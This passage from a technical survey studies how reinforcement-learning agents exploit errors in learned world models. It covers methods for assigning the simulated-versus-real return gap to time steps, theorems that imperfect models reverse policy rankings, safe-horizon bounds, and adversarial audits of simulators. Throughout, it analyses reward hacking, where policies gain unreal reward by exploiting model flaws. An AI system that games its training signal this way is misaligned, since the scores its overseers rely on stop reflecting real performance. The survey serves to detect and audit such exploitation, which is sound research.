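The pseudocode does not settle the question, because it is the same as the pseudocode for the earlier method of crediting actions and takes no world model as input. Run as written, it could not have found the penalties in the grid world. The policy would repeat its recorded action, and the pseudocode would then copy the recorded reward, including the penalty.

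The choice can change which time step the gap is assigned to. Suppose the model fails to predict both a small bump at step 1, which shifts the real cart by a centimetre but loses no points, and a skid at step 3, which loses 10 points.

| | If the model continues | If the real floor continues |
|---|---|---|
| Points recovered by replacing step 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Points recovered by replacing step 3 | 10 | 10 |
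| Points recovered by replacing both | 10 | 10 |
| Credit for the bump | 5 | 0 |
| Credit for the skid | 5 | 10 |

Removing the bump moves the cart off its recorded path. If the model then simulates the rest of the run, the skid never happens, and the harmless bump gets half the credit. Shah describes a similar problem with language agents. Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to cause the failure.

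The Pong results fit the version in which the real environment continues. Li and colleagues explain that repairing a harmless blackout leaves the two harmful ones in place, which would not be true if the unmodified game took over as soon as the paddle moved differently.

That version requires a real environment that can continue from any state a hybrid rollout reaches. The game simulators can save and restore their states, but a warehouse floor cannot. The other version needs only the recorded run and a model that can start from recorded states. An auditor might well have both, but this version can assign the gap to the wrong step.

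It would also rely on the learned model to predict when things go wrong, which current video models do poorly. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five robot policies on 20 tasks in seven video models and a physics simulator, and compared the stages at which the policies failed. The video model that best tracked success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator on success but only 0.05 on the stage of failure. Repeating the runs in the simulator gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90. On one task, a policy failed to grasp a small block in 66% of simulator runs but only 6% of runs in one video model, where it mostly failed later, when placing a block.

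Random events can also distort the credit, because Li and colleagues redraw them all when a hybrid rollout leaves the path. If a gust of wind hit the cart in the recorded run, a small earlier change in position could trigger a redraw that removes the gust, and the earlier step would get credit for better luck. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained on recorded transitions cannot by itself predict what a different action would have led to under the same hidden disturbance, only the average over disturbances. The paper proposes measuring how far the disturbance moved the recorded outcome from the model's prediction, then shifting the prediction for the new action by the same amount.

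### From lost points to unreal rewards

The method explains points that an agent lost in a real run. An auditor who suspects exploitation needs to explain rewards in a simulated run that the agent would not have earned in reality. In principle, the auditor could reverse the method by recording a simulated run, substituting the real dynamics at chosen steps, and crediting each step with the points that disappear. Using the real dynamics at every step would turn the rollout into a real run from the same start, so on average the credits would add up to the return gap (simulated minus real).

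Suppose the cart drops a parcel beside a shelf at step 12 of a simulated run, but the model has it land on the shelf, which earns 10 points. Replacing the model with the real dynamics at step 12 alone would leave the parcel on the floor and remove those points, so the 10-point gap would go to step 12, where the model was wrong.

In this direction the model can continue from any state, so only the chosen steps need the real environment. But each stretch of real steps has to begin in a state the model imagined. To find one responsible step in a 50-step run, the block search would need about 200 real steps, from up to 18 imagined starting states. Lu and colleagues did something similar in their reset test, one step at a time, but only in a physics simulator. With a latent model, the auditor would first have to translate the latent code into a physical state, and Berger and colleagues had to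 train a decoder to do this. Someone would also have to score the real steps without the learned reward model.

Randomness is easier to control in the world model than in the real environment. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) points out that the random draws behind a world model's rollout are known exactly, so two branches can share them. The real environment's draws usually cannot be repeated, so the auditor would have to run each real stretch several times and average the results.

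Language agents that use software tools are probably the best candidates for this test. If a simulated refund tool confirms a refund, an auditor can write the imagined order into a test database and make the same call to the real tool. *DoVer* (Ma et al., 2026) already tests explanations of failure by intervening, though it changes the agents' plans and messages rather than the tools. Resuming from the altered step turned 18% to 28% of failed trials into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the explanations.

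Even software can be hard to restore exactly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and restored them into programs started with the same random seed. The saved data matched perfectly, but the restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The runs diverged because the saved data omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every run matched the original.

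## Proofs about when a model's ranking of policies can be trusted

Assigning the gap to time steps explains one policy's result in one run. A proof can cover every policy at once, and it can be limited to whether the model ranks policies correctly, which is possible even when return gaps are large. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026), Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues study when a model ranks every pair of policies correctly. They prove that on large policy sets, there are almost no cases between a perfect ranking and one that puts some pair in the wrong order.

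### Two policies in the wrong order

Their definition compares the real dynamics with a model's dynamics, for a given reward function and a given set of policies. The model is exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

R(π) > R(π′) and S(π′) > S(π)

where R and S are again the real and simulated returns. Both returns use the same reward function, so the definition leaves out errors in a learned reward model.

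Suppose the warehouse cart earns one point for every step on which it is running, and it can drive in the left or the right lane. On the real floor the left lane is safe, but each step in the right lane carries a 1% chance of a permanent breakdown. The model has the two lanes the wrong way round. With an effective horizon of 11 steps (γ = 10/11), the returns are:

| Policy | Real return | Simulated return |
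|---|---|---|
| Always left | 11 | 10 |
| Always right | 10 | 11 |

The model misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step, yet it ranks the policies in the wrong order. An agent that switched from left to right during training would gain 1 point in the model and lose 1 on the real floor. Its surviving gain would be −1 and its error-driven gain would be 2. A reversal always combines a positive simulated gain with an even larger error-driven gain.

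### Large policy sets

In their main theorem, Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that if a policy set contains an open subset, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent transition models is exploitable, meaning the models rank at least two policies in opposite orders. An open subset includes some policy and every policy that differs from it slightly, where the action probabilities in each state can change independently. The theorem excludes trivial models, which give every policy in the set the same return, and equivalent models, which rank all the policies exactly as reality does, because neither can reverse the order of two policies.

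The theorem rules out a model whose ranking differs from the real one only in its ties, for example by giving two policies the same score when one is really better. If the rankings differ at all, the model must reverse the true order of at least two policies in the set. But an imperfect model, such as one that gets only the colour of the shelves wrong, can still rank the policies correctly.

Considering only good policies doesn't rule out reversals, because the result also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed amount of the best. Skalse and colleagues had suggested that reward hacking among low-scoring policies might not matter, since a good learning algorithm would not produce them. The result also holds for policies that are nearly deterministic.

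The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions. They also exclude neural networks with fewer weights than the environment has states, because such a network can't adjust its behaviour in every state independently. Its policies may well include reversed pairs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

### Why a small disagreement is enough

Suppose the cart can raise or lower its probability of driving fast at two corners, A and B. For a small change of fixed size, the returns change as follows:

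| Change | Real return | Simulated return |
|---|---|---|
| Faster at A | +2 | +1 |
| Faster at B | +1 | +2 |
| Faster at B, slower at A | −1 | +1 |

The model correctly predicts whether each single change helps or hurts, and is wrong only about the size of the effect. That error is enough to reverse the ranking of policies, because trading speed at A for speed at B looks like an improvement in the model but is actually a loss.

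The gradient of the real return is (2, 1), and the gradient of the simulated return is (1, 2). Whenever the two gradients point in different directions, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along that change give a reversed pair, meaning two policies that the returns rank in opposite orders.

In the only other case, the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open subset. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so a pattern that holds throughout a small region must hold everywhere. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to show that the two returns rank all policies identically, which makes the model equivalent.

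### Finite sets and reward hacking

Developers often compare a short list of saved policies, and the theorem doesn't apply to a finite list. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues had proved a reassuring result about finite sets: whatever the true reward, some other non-trivial reward ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the proof needs an extra condition, which rarely fails.)

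No such general guarantee exists for models. The counterexample has two states and three policies: one earns a point at every step, one never earns any, and the third earns a point in one state but not in the other. Every possible model ranks these three in the same order, so no model can change the ranking without a reversal. Exploitation is therefore impossible in this task. The two lane policies show that a finite set can also contain a reversal. Which finite sets are safe remains an open question.

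Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking in the real environment. The construction uses visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. On the real floor, the left policy spends 11 steps running in the left lane. The right policy spends 10 steps running in the right lane and 1 broken down. Subtracting the left policy's counts from the right policy's gives a new reward of −11 for each running step on the left, 10 for each running step on the right, and 1 for each step broken down. With this reward, the right policy earns 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101 and the left policy earns 11 × (−11) = −121, so the worse policy scores higher even though the dynamics are correct.

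This reward is meant to connect the two theories. No engineer would write such a reward, and it reproduces the model's mistake only for this one pair.

An error in the reward can't always be converted into an error in the dynamics. Suppose the owner wants the cart's warning light on at every step, but the programmed reward gives points for keeping it off. This reward reverses the ranking of "always on" and "always off". No error in the dynamics could reverse it, because the points depend only on the cart's action, not on where it goes.

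### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a tolerance ε. They call a model ε-exploitable only if one policy is better than another by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε in the model.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. The safe horizon is

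H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no longer than H, the model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and H is 11. The lane example has this horizon, and both of its differences are exactly 1 point. With any longer horizon they would exceed 1, so the formula cannot be improved without further assumptions.

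If two policies have opposite rankings in the model and the real environment, by more than ε in each, their return gaps (model return minus real return) differ by more than 2ε, so at least one gap must be larger than ε in size. The proof uses the tight simulation lemma of Lobel and Parr, which bounds every gap, and H is the horizon at which that bound equals ε.

A simpler rule is that the effective horizon should be shorter than √(ε/δ), which gives a limit of 10 here instead of 11. By this rule, doubling the horizon requires cutting the model error to a quarter. Under the full formula with γ = 0.99, a common setting, keeping reversals to 1 point or less requires a model that misplaces at most about 0.01% of the probability at any step. A model that misplaces 1% can produce reversals of almost 50 points on both sides, out of a maximum return of 100.

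The measure δ also works poorly for robots. If the cart moves deterministically and the model places it a millimetre from its true position, all of the predicted probability is on the wrong position. Then δ = 1, and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε steps, even if the error is harmless.

### How large a reversal is, and how often training finds it

The main theorem shows that a reversed pair exists but not how large the reversal is. The safe horizon bounds the size, often loosely. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared two exploitable models. The largest reversal was 0.66 points for the model with δ = 0.81, against a bound of 8.79, and 4.35 points for the model with δ = 0.64, against a bound of 8.52. The less accurate model had the smaller reversal, so δ alone is a poor predictor of reversal size.

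The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the reversed pair. An agent that follows the simulated gradient speeds up at both corners, twice as much at B as at A. To a first approximation, this raises the simulated return by 5 points and the real return by 4, so most of the simulated gain is real even though a reversed pair is close by.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that wrong rewards barely affect policy-gradient training if they concern only outputs that the starting policy rarely produces, because each output's influence on an update is proportional to its probability. The proof is about reward models, so it only suggests that the same may be true of errors in the dynamics.

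A planner that tries many action sequences may have less protection. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that search inside published latent world models. In each round, one of these planners samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples new ones around them. Tian and colleagues ran each round's plan in a simulator that served as the real environment.

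On 148 problems that required moving between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In the 61 problems where a failed final plan could be compared with an earlier successful one, the failed plan always had the lower predicted cost, so the model ranked the two plans in the wrong order.

Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 0% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The rate was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six. These rates probably overstate the harm from longer search. On the two-room task, 82% of problems had a successful plan in some round, but no single round solved more than 56%, so the plans for many problems alternated between success and failure. The fall in the success rate from 56% to 39% is a more cautious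 measure of the harm.

Rankings also protect only an agent that chooses by simulated return. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example with three actions whose true rewards are 0, 0 and c. The model raises only the first reward, by a tiny amount, so it is nearly exact for every policy. An agent that maximised simulated return would choose the third action, but one that responded to the tiny increase by choosing the first would still lose c.

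### Separate limits for dynamics and reward errors

Any limit on the return gap also protects some rankings. If no policy's gap is larger than B in size, a simulated lead of more than 2B guarantees that the leading policy is really better. Timor and colleagues provide such a limit for continuous states. It measures dynamics error by distance, so a millimetre counts as a millimetre, and it includes errors in a learned reward model:

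|S − R| ≤ ε_rew/(1−γ) + γ·L_r·(1+L_π)·ε_dyn / [(1−γ)·(1 − γ·L_f·(1+L_π))]

Here ε_rew is the largest reward error and ε_dyn is the largest distance between the predicted and true next states. If two state-action pairs are a small distance apart, their next states are at most L_f times that distance apart and their rewards differ by at most L_r times that distance. Likewise, the policy's actions in two nearby states are at most L_π times as far apart as the states.

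Suppose γ = 0.9, L_r = 1, L_π = 0.25 and L_f = 0.8. The formula then multiplies reward error by 10 and dynamics error by 112.5, so a reward error of 0.1 adds at most 1 point to the gap, and a dynamics error of 0.01 adds at most about 1.1. If L_f were 0.4, small differences would shrink faster, and the same dynamics error would add at most about 0.2.

The lemma assumes deterministic dynamics and requires γ·L_f·(1+L_π) to be less than 1, so that discounting outweighs any growth of errors. Many robots will violate this condition. For example, a centimetre's difference in the cart's position can determine whether it passes a shelf or crashes, which makes L_f very large. Timor and colleagues' proof uses the L_f and L_r of the real environment, which an auditor may not know. The same argument works with the constants of the learned networks, which are easier to estimate. In either case, the largest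 errors over all states remain unknown.

Each term is only an upper bound on how much one source contributes to the gap, so the terms can be misleading when used to attribute the gap to its sources, as Timor and colleagues propose. In their own experiments, they used the two coefficients to predict the best ratio of dynamics data to reward data for a fixed budget. The median prediction across 30 linear control problems was about 2,000 times too high.

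Predictions were much more accurate when they were based on measurements of how sensitive the return was to a small change in each model. In 18 artificial problems with nonlinear value functions, the typical error was about 6%. An auditor could use these sensitivities to judge which model matters more, but measuring them requires computing returns under the true dynamics and reward as well as under altered versions.

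### Searching for the largest gap

Instead of calculating a ceiling, an auditor can look for a policy that the model scores badly wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, build this search into the training of the model. They describe a game between two players with the objective

min over models, max over policies, of |R(π) − S(π)|

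The adversary looks for the policy with the largest return gap in either direction, and the other player adjusts the model to shrink that gap.

Searching over all policies directly is hard, so Dann and colleagues turn the adversary's problem into ordinary reinforcement learning. The adversary acts in the real environment and earns a reward at each step equal to the distance between the model's prediction and what really happens. They prove that the largest return gap is at most γ·L_v times the highest total reward the adversary can earn, where L_v limits how sharply the simulated value changes between nearby states.

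The paper calls this a duality, but the theorem holds in only one direction. Large prediction errors do not imply a large return gap. For example, a cart that spins on an oil patch may accumulate large prediction errors without affecting its deliveries. It would then do very well at the adversary's task while having a return gap of zero.

In practice, a critic network estimates the prediction error, and the policy that collects new data steers toward places where the estimate is high. Dann and colleagues first tested this on five simulated control tasks. The initial data contained too few examples of sensitive situations, such as a robot's foot striking the ground. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error, averaged over five runs.

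| Task | Standard model, all states | Adversarial, all states | Standard model, sensitive states | Adversarial, sensitive states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The adversarial method was better in sensitive states on every task. But it also kept collecting data after the initial set, which was all the standard model had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the game.

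A second experiment was fairer because both methods spent a million steps in the real environment, and the standard method used a reward-seeking agent to collect its data. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside each finished simulator. The policy's real return was close to the best possible on all four tasks with the adversarial method, but poor on three of them with the standard method. Both methods fitted their finished simulators by ordinary likelihood training, so the improvement probably came from better data rather than a better training objective.

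### The search as an audit

An auditor could run the adversary against a finished model without retraining it. If the adversary finds a policy and the auditor measures both of its returns, the worst gap must be at least as large as the difference between them. If the adversary finds nothing, the evidence is weaker, because the search may have been poor. The theorem's upper bound holds only for the best possible adversary and requires a reliable value for L_v. Dann and colleagues report prediction errors and real returns but not the largest gap, so their experiments don't show how close the search comes to the worst case.

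The search also has to run in the real environment, and it is designed to visit situations where the model's predictions fail, which would be risky on a warehouse floor.

An adversary can also focus on errors that no useful policy would encounter. In *PROWL* (2026), an adversary rewarded for a world model's errors began swinging the camera rapidly when the penalty for departing from a reference policy was weak. A stronger penalty prevented this. Dann and colleagues similarly reward their adversary for doing the task well, so that it doesn't focus on how a robot tumbles after falling.

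An auditor checking a gain should maximise simulated return minus real return, rather than the absolute gap between them. The absolute gap also counts policies that the model underrates, which training in the model would tend to avoid. Since the earlier policy's gap is fixed, the policy with the largest value of this difference also has the largest possible error-driven gain. Starting the search from the audited policy and allowing only small changes would show whether a little more training could widen its gap.
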